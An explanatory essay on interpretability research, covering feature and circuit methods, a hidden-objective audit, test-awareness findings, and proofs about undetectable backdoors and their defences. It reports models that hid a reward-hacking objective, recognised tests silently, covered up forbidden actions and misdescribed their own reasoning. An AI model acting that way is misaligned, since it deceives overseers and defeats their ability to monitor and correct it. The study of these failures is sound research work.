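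Chatbots have learned many nearly arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of politicians. People can understand a collection of such facts without summarising it. A phone book has no short summary, but anyone can look up a number, correct a wrong one or explain what the book is for. However, phone books are in alphabetical order, whereas a network comes with no index showing which weights hold which fact, so researchers would have to make one.

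The risky exceptions that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott may be hard to understand partly because there are too many to summarise. If a model has learned thousands of unrelated exceptions to a rule, a full explanation has to list them all. Someone who only wants to know whether the model ever gives instructions for making a weapon doesn't need the full list, but needs a way to find the exceptions that matter.

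### Does one person have to understand it all?

The comparison between a terabyte and a paragraph assumes that one person must hold the whole explanation in mind at once. People do not demand this of other large systems. Nobody knows every line of the Linux kernel or all of the roughly six million parts of a Boeing 747. Different people understand different parts and rely on one another for the rest.

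This works because engineers limit how the parts affect one another. A wing's designers need to know the weight and thrust of the engine, but not the shape of every blade inside it. A programmer can use a sorting function without reading its code, as long as its description is accurate.

Shared understanding of a system can fail when people do not hear about a change in one part that matters to them. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software responding to faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made this software more powerful during development, but some officials assessing the aircraft did not know about the change.

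Training sometimes produces separable parts, even though nobody designs a network's internal boundaries and its parts may affect one another in many ways. In the network that adds modulo 113, 44 neurons work almost entirely with the frequency k = 14, so one researcher could study them while another studied a different group. We need experiments to find out whether large models divide up as neatly, because their size doesn't settle the question.

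Sarkar calculated that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. There may also be too few people to read explanations of every part of a much larger model, in which case AI systems would have to do most of the reading.

### Explanations on demand

People rarely need to explain everything about a system at once. In one of Sarkar's examples, an employee explains that he was late because his bus was cancelled and he had to walk. He doesn't mention his neurons, but he answers the question. Such explanations usually compare what happened with what the listener had expected.

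An AI system could explain a network on request by examining the relevant parts and writing a paragraph about one decision or one kind of danger. Nobody would have to read a complete explanation, just as people can look something up in an encyclopedia without reading all of it.

People would have to trust the system that writes the explanations. It might make plausible-sounding mistakes or have an incentive to mislead them. Sarkar imagines a model that learns to adapt its explanations to keep people using it.

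People can check a random sample of the explanations, which is likely to reveal frequent mistakes but miss a single important one. Suppose an AI system writes a million explanations and people check 100. If 5% are wrong, the chance that all 100 in the sample are right is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, so the check will almost certainly reveal a problem. But if only one of the million is wrong, the chance of finding it is one in 10,000.

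For important explanations, people can ask for claims they can test. If an AI system reports that a certain group of neurons makes a model refuse dangerous requests, researchers can switch those neurons off and see whether the model stops refusing, much as Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies. In some cases the AI system could also supply a proof for a program to check, but a claim like "the model refused because it thought the user was lying" is hard to make precise enough to prove. A second AI system could look for cases where such an explanation fails, though two systems trained in similar ways might overlook the same cases.

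## What researchers have recovered from trained networks

Researchers have no formula for what a chatbot computes, so to understand one they have to start by finding out what its parts respond to. Several companies have done this with their own commercial models, and their results are the most direct test of the claim that nobody can understand a large network.

### Finding concepts in a network's activity

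When a network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. In early studies, many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts.

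Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It could use these pairs of activations:

- French: (1, 0)
- music: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

For a text about French cooking, the first and last pairs add up to (0.5, −0.87). Neither number means much alone, but someone who knew the three pairs could work out what the text is about.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for such patterns without knowing the concepts in advance:

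1. Researchers record a model's activations on a large amount of text.
2. The autoencoder turns each set of activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, which are all zero or positive.
3. It multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's pattern and adds up the results, to rebuild the original activations.
4. Training adjusts the patterns to make the following total as small as possible:

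(distance between original and rebuilt activations)<sup>2</sup> + λ × (sum of feature strengths)

The constant λ sets how strongly the autoencoder favours using few features. In the example, French and cooking at strength 1 rebuild the activations exactly. Music at strength −1 would too, but the method does not allow negative strengths.

Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. People cannot label millions of features by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system in which language models write the labels and help score them.

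### How circuit tracing works

A list of labelled features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes a way to find the steps in between:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the model's neurons. It consists of features that are mostly off, as in a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the neurons will output.
2. They run one prompt through the model. Wherever the replacement gets the numbers wrong, they add a correction, which nobody can interpret. They copy the model's attention, the part that moves information between words, without trying to explain it.
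3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Because the attention is fixed, the contributions simply add up. If a feature has strength 3 and its connection to a later feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5.
4. They drop the features that contribute little, and group the rest by meaning.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen some of the features, and check that it responds as the diagram predicts.

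The last step is essential because the diagram describes the replacement, which only approximates the model.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a replacement with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

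The diagram showed both. One path led straight from Dallas to Austin. On another, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that prepare the model to name a capital. Together these led to "Austin". The researchers then changed the features in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names another state's capital |
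| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. This is good evidence that the model uses a step that represents Texas.

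But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are among the successes, and they estimate that even these capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also cannot show why attention goes where it does. For instance, when the model gives the opposite of "small", an important step seems to work by redirecting attention.

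Researchers cannot rely on a model's own explanation of how it reached an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, some features computed an approximate sum, near 92, while others computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked to explain, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also make networks easier to understand by training them to have a simpler structure. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small transformers that learned to continue Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

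Researchers wrote 20 simple tests with two possible continuations each. For each test, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every part of the network outside it was frozen at its own average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged the network's performance on that test.

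In one test, the network has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

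Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects each opening bracket and averages the result over all the text so far. A nested list with two opening brackets among 40 symbols therefore gives the same average, 0.05, as a simple list with one among 20. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the network would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability.

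Here the researchers used their knowledge of a mechanism to predict a failure they had not yet seen, which is close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding.

Gao and colleagues chose the circuits that looked simplest, and each took about a day of work. Their sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability. They have not been able to keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect to explain the leading models fully in this way. They accept that more capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

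A sparse network might still help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, along with simple translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's quotation-mark signal and translated the change into the ordinary network's activations, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect.

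*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse networks, far more than in an ordinary network.

### Changing what a model does

Researchers have had more success changing large models than explaining them. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for possible rhymes were often active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it wrote the second line of a couplet. When they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 random poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

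In preliminary work on the same model, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report a more useful change in *Circuits Updates*. The model correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to a feature connected with refusal, which made the model pay less attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that single feature raised accuracy to 93%.

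Prompting is often an easier way to change a model's behaviour than changing its features. In early 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared several methods of making two of Google's Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders did poorly. But a prompt cannot show whether a model's answer about Dallas depends on a step that represents Texas, so changing features is still useful for testing explanations.

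### Descriptions in ordinary language

Someone still has to interpret the features and diagrams. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models at Anthropic to describe the activations of a large language model (LLM) in words. They used two copies of the model under study. One writes a short description of a set of activations, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

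This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in theory develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method helped solve a problem with Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's strongest models in early 2026. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

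Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they report such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In its answers to the problems, the model hardly ever mentioned that it was being tested.

These percentages are rough, because the researchers sampled 50 points in each answer and counted the answer if any point showed a sign. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found fewer signs than the model's written reasoning contained. But the results changed as expected when the researchers changed the tests. In eleven sets of tests, more realistic wording never increased the signs and often reduced them.

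The descriptions also contain many false claims. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about general themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring words. Researchers can catch an invented quotation by reading the text, but they have no record of the model's reasoning to check a description against. They therefore use the descriptions mainly as a source of ideas, which they then test by other methods.

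### The search for a hidden objective

To test whether their tools can reveal a secret objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues built such a model from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and teams of investigators tried to discover its objective.

The model's secret involved reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly score too highly, such as recipes that include chocolate. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator had to find the common reason for the odd behaviour, not just an example of it such as adding chocolate to recipes.

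Success in this early work depended on access to the training data. This is a serious limitation because, as Anthropic points out, the revealing data might be extremely rare in practice, or no specific data might be responsible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the search in 2026 with AI agents as investigators. Without access to the training data, agents that could read descriptions of the activations found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting the behaviours.

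When the agents had only the first set of training documents, which included the invented ones, they found the fictional study almost immediately with a simple search for a term like "reward model", and the descriptions gave them no further advantage.

The researchers also knew which layer to take activations from, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers, so even a success rate of about one in seven may be optimistic.

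### Pictures that barely changed

The saliency map, an older method, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the explanation looks right, so people easily accept that the network was using the bird.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The network lost its ability to recognise anything, so a saliency map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the higher layers were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. Two other methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed the test.

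Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld replied in 2021 that the choice of images affected some of these results. If a picture contains one obvious object, reasonable maps of two very different networks may both highlight it. The reply weakens the case against particular methods, but judging a map by how sensible it looks is still risky.

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automatic scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A feature with a convincing label may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than something the model learned. Experiments like the one with Dallas and Texas are better evidence because they test how the model uses a feature.

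### When a simpler detector works better

In March 2025 Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect messages from users who intended harm, including kinds of message not in the training examples.

The simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the message if the total is high enough. It was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of message. A probe that could use only one feature from a sparse autoencoder did badly. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of message but clearly worse on new ones.

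A linear probe did worse on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to put less work into autoencoders.

Kenny Peng and colleagues argued later that year that such comparisons overlook what sparse autoencoders do best, which is to reveal concepts that nobody thought of. To train a probe, people have to know what they are looking for and collect labelled examples. This defence is reasonable, although the autoencoders missed the concept that mattered in the search for the hidden objective.

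The probe's success also shows that people can make useful predictions without an explanation. The probe detects harmful intent very well, but it does not show how the model recognises that intent or how the model will respond.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

Researchers may have been solving the wrong problem with sparse autoencoders. In the essay behind the news reports of October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons can be interpreted without one. In 2023, Anthropic studied a small model in which the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Using better tools on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, and counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, he now estimates that about 90% have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. He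 reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

One researcher thinks that many neurons looked confusing because each began by detecting one thing and then came to detect related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. He also improved the design of an old image network and retrained it. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the new version were.

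Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak a response has to be before he ignores it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters welcomes the work of Cammarata's company but points out that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A label that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit in those situations.

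Even if every label is right, researchers still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer. But if Cammarata is right about the neurons, researchers can at least study the model itself instead of an imperfect replacement.

### Several explanations for one network

A deeper objection is that more than one explanation may fit the same network. A simple example is the small network from the discussion of perceptrons, which switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Its first neuron adds the inputs, and its second outputs a positive number only when both are on.

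If we record only whether each neuron is on or off, two accounts of the network fit. In one, the first neuron detects whether at least one input is on, the second detects whether both are, and the output means "at least one but not both". In the other, the first neuron counts the inputs that are on, and the second corrects the count when it reaches two. The exact values support the counting account, because the first neuron gives 2 when both inputs are on.

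In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases by training very small networks on simple logical tasks and checking every possible explanation of certain kinds. In one network that did the same task as the example, they found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in more than 500 ways, on average.

Researchers also started with a proposed algorithm and looked for places in the network that could be carrying it out, and again they found many. So even an explanation that is perfectly accurate on every input may not be the only one.

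Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control a network. Physicists can correctly describe a pendulum either by the forces on it or by its energy. Competing explanations are a problem when they disagree about inputs that nobody has tried, but researchers can then try those inputs. Later researchers did much the same with the Clock and the Pizza when they measured more of the network and concluded that one account was wrong.

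A common way to test an explanation of how a network works is to match each step of a proposed algorithm with a pattern in the network's activations, then change the pattern and see whether the network responds as the algorithm would. Researchers have to choose how to translate between the activations and the steps. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that if this translation can be as complicated as researchers like, any network can be matched with any algorithm. They even obtained perfect matches for language models with random weights, which could not do the task the algorithm solves.

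With a complicated enough codebook, someone could decode a phone book as *Hamlet*. Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing only simple translations, such as weighted sums of activations, and testing them on new inputs. This approach assumes that networks store information in a simple form. The success of linear probes suggests that they often do, but nobody has shown that this is always true.

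This objection applies more strongly to ordinary-language descriptions of activations, because whole language models are used to translate the activations into words. Independent checks, such as finding the faulty training examples behind the Russian answers, are therefore more convincing than an accurate reconstruction.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a related doubt in their 2017 paper "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

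The researchers removed one transistor at a time and found some whose removal stopped only one of the games from running. Each of these transistors does some small, general job, such as part of an addition, which that game happened to need, but a neuroscientist might conclude that they were *Donkey Kong* transistors. The researchers also compared the transistors' activity with the brightness of the screen and searched for patterns across the whole chip. They found plenty of structure, but none of it showed how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

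Some interpretability research has the same weakness. If removing a neuron stops a network from recognising dogs, the neuron may do something more general that dog recognition requires. Researchers need to show what the part does as well as when the network fails without it. Gao and colleagues did this for the bracket circuit by using its mechanism to predict a new kind of mistake.

The comparison between a chip and a network has limits too, because a game's rules are in its software and nobody could learn them from the chip's wiring alone, whereas a network's abilities are in its weights. Researchers can also test their methods on networks they already understand. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which translates a known program into the weights of a transformer, and other researchers have used it to check whether a circuit-finding method recovers the right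 parts. But such networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on a chatbot.

### Why the laboratories changed course

The negative results were one reason Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its aims. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team now chooses problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and suit its skills. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says one influence was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested.

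Lindsey, at Anthropic, attributes the change partly to new problems with the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models when they did.

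Lindsey's team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but it still develops new tools for looking inside models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations.

The laboratories' decisions are evidence that full explanations of large models are not close. They are weaker evidence that such explanations are impossible, since a team may sensibly postpone a long project when it has urgent problems.

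### How far each kind of understanding has got

The claim that nobody can interpret large networks is true of some kinds of understanding so far and false of others.

| | Small networks | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Nearly complete accounts of networks that add; complete circuits for a few coding tasks | Some of the steps behind some answers |
| Change | Targeted changes with known reasons | Many targeted changes, though some fail or have odd effects |
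| Predict | New failures, from knowledge of a circuit | Particular things, such as harmful intent, but not behaviour in general |
| Guarantee | Proofs for limited ranges of inputs | Almost nothing |

The small networks here have between a few thousand and tens of millions of weights. Anthropic has not published the sizes of its Claude models, but people generally assume they have at least billions of weights. At that size, change is the most advanced of the four abilities, because researchers can often alter a behaviour after identifying only one of its causes.

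A guarantee requires much more, because it has to cover every cause of a behaviour, including causes nobody has found. The diagram of the Dallas answer, for example, cannot rule out other paths to "Austin", because it includes corrections that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues could not give a fuller account because their replacement model was inaccurate and their method could not explain attention. NP-hardness did not stop them, since they were not looking for the smallest circuit. Researchers may be able to improve both the replacement model and the method.

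## Networks built to hide what they do

Apart from the model that Marks and colleagues trained to hide an objective, nobody designed the networks in these studies to resist inspection. Someone who wants to build a network that resists inspection can use methods developed by cryptographers, who have worked for decades on hiding information from people who can see everything except a short key.

### A short message that nobody can read

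AES, a widely used encryption method, follows a published rule that a student could program in an afternoon. It mixes a message with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can reverse the process. The shortest AES keys are 128 bits long, and there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible keys of that length. A computer that tried a billion billion a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

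The large number of possible keys would not protect a message if attackers could work out the key one piece at a time. AES is therefore designed so that changing a single bit of the key changes about half the bits of the scrambled message. A key with 127 of its 128 bits correct produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does, so attackers can't tell when they are close.

Encryption also shows that a short explanation can exist and still be out of reach. An encrypted terabyte of zeros has a very short description: the encryption rule, the key and the words "a terabyte of zeros". To people without the key, it looks like a terabyte of random bits.

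Many NP-hard problems are hard only in the worst case, but the designer of a cipher tries to make nearly every case hard.

Someone inspecting a neural network has an advantage over someone intercepting a message, because the inspector has the whole machine and can run it. Even so, a machine can contain a secret that the inspector cannot extract. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known method on an ordinary computer can quickly recover them from their product if they are large enough. Cryptographers call a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse a one-way function.

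### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a secret input called the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays another company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor, then sell applicants a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval. The bank can test the network on old applications, but these are very unlikely to contain a trigger.

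Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a company can hide such a backdoor from any inspector with a realistic amount of computing time. One of their results covers inspectors who can only give the network inputs and see its answers, and a stronger one covers inspectors who can read every weight.

| | Inspector sees only answers | Inspector sees all weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector cannot do | Find any input on which the backdoored network differs from the original | Tell a backdoored network from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing |
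| Networks covered | Any | Two kinds with one hidden layer, built on random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about hidden cliques, are hard |

The weaker result applies to all networks. An inspector who read the weights could not find a trigger, but might notice that somebody had tampered with the network. The stronger result, in which the tampering is hidden too, covers only very simple networks. Developers of modern networks usually start with random weights and then train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden this well would survive that training. They call the result a proof of concept.

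The stronger result also implies that no verifier can quickly prove, for most honest networks of these two kinds, that no small change to an input alters the answer. Such a verifier would always fail on a backdoored network, where the statement is false, so the bank could use it to detect backdoors, which the theorem rules out. If backdoors can be hidden this well, an honest company cannot get a quick proof that its own network has none.

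The bank can still protect itself without detecting a backdoor. It can supply the random numbers for the training and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data. This works if the company provides only computing power, but it is much harder if the bank also relies on the company's expertise to design the training. The bank can also run the network on many slightly altered copies of each application and average the answers. This cancels any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the alterations, but a company that knows the size of the alterations can prepare a backdoor that relies on larger changes.

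Cryptographers have proved related limits for filters, the programs that screen what goes into a model or comes out of it.

### A game between attacker and defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an easier job. The defender does not have to say whether a network has a backdoor, only whether a particular input is triggering one. They describe this as a game:

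1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and how often each input will occur.
2. Chance picks one of these inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f*, which gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

Both functions must belong to a class that the defender knows, and the defender can read the whole function.

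The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could evade detection. Suppose every function in the class returns "yes" for exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that returns "yes" for the trigger and an f* that returns "yes" for some other input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function with a single "yes" and an input for which it returns "no".

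Whether the defender can win depends on the class. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose credit score is at least some threshold, and scores from 0 to 999 are equally common. The honest threshold is 500, and the randomly chosen trigger is 730. To refuse an applicant with that score, the attacker has to raise the threshold to 731, which changes the decision for 23% of applicants. If the attacker may change only 1% of decisions, the attack is possible only for triggers from 490 to 509, which are 2% of all scores.

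Now suppose the bank uses a table that lists a decision for each score. If the decisions follow no pattern, the attacker can change one and the defender cannot see that anything is wrong.

The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs to which the functions can give every possible combination of answers. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold approves a score of 400 and refuses 600. For the tables it is 1,000. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

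To win, the defender trains a new function on a random sample of the given function's outputs, then runs it on the suspicious input. If the attacker has changed the output for one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 will miss all the changed ones about 82% of the time. The new function then learns only the normal behaviour and will usually give the normal output on the trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most of the new functions give a different output from the given one.

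Rare triggers are harder to find by testing, but they make this defence work better. For a large model, though, triggers would have to be extremely rare for the defence to work, because a network with billions of weights can have a VC dimension in the billions or more.

Training so many new functions may also take far too long. Christiano and colleagues showed that a fast defence exists whenever a fast method can learn the class from examples. In some cases the defender can do better by inspecting the function itself. Suppose the function is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, and all inputs are equally likely. Each question halves the remaining inputs, so a path with 20 questions handles about one input in a million. A backdoor that changes very few answers therefore needs a long path in either the honest flowchart or the backdoored one. But if the honest flowchart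 has 1,000 end points, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of following a path of 20 questions or more. The defender can therefore trace the suspicious input's path and flag the input if the path is unusually long.

Christiano and colleagues proved that no such defence works for all logic circuits, which are made of AND, OR and NOT gates. For this class, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. Neural networks can imitate logic circuits of about the same size, so the result also applies to the class of all neural networks.

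The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell which one a rewritten version came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to do this under assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether a fast defence exists for circuits with only a few layers of gates.

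### The no-coincidence conjecture

Even a disguised circuit has an explanation, which the person who disguised it could write down. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, suspect that something similar is true of every circuit with a sufficiently surprising property. Eric Neyman set out a precise version in 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Nobody has proved that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the digits of π, but mathematicians believe it. If 11% of the digits were threes, Gowers would expect there to be a reason.

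Neyman's version is about reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. The circuit's input and output are each 3n bits long. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

Suppose n is 10. About a million inputs (2<sup>20</sup>) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of getting none is about e<sup>−1,024</sup>, or 10<sup>−445</sup>. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

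The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, and for which:

- every circuit with property P has an explanation that the checker accepts, and whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit (at most the square or cube of the size, for example); and
- for 99% of random circuits, the checker accepts no explanation at all.

The checker may make mistakes, so an explanation is weaker than a proof. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most specialists doubt that equality, which would mean that every SAT problem without a solution has a short proof that there is none.

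The conjecture also does not say that anyone can find the explanation. For a disguised circuit, the explanation could consist of the original circuit, an explanation of the original, and a record of how somebody disguised it. The checker could repeat the disguising and see whether the result matches the disguised circuit. Someone who has only the disguised circuit may never find this explanation, just as someone who has only an encrypted message may never find the key.

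Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. A post from March 2025, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, showed that with one further plausible assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Neyman reported that small circuits with the property, built in a way a reader suggested, had a very obvious structure. This is weak evidence, because small circuits have little room for hidden structure.

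### Estimating rare disasters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on a related idea, the matching sampling principle, which its paper *Competing with sampling* introduced in November 2025. People can estimate how often a network does something by running it on random inputs and counting. According to the principle, with a suitable explanation of the network, they can always get an estimate at least as good, in about the same time, by reasoning from the network's structure.

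Such reasoning could reveal dangers that tests would miss. Suppose a disaster happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a disaster is 10<sup>−18</sup>, and testers would need about 10<sup>18</sup> random inputs to see one. If they know the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability with about a million inputs and multiply the results.

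The estimate must also not depend on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network gives the answer 1 on a hundred inputs and nothing in its structure explains why, the method may count only those hundred. This restriction is useful for backdoored networks, which behave well on nearly every input anyone tries.

ARC does not expect people to read these explanations, which could be as long and incomprehensible as the network. A program would use them. So ARC's aim is compatible with the argument that networks are too large for a person to understand.

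By June 2026 the researchers had a method that beat sampling for simple networks with random weights, but they had made much less progress in describing the structure that training adds. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says they did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

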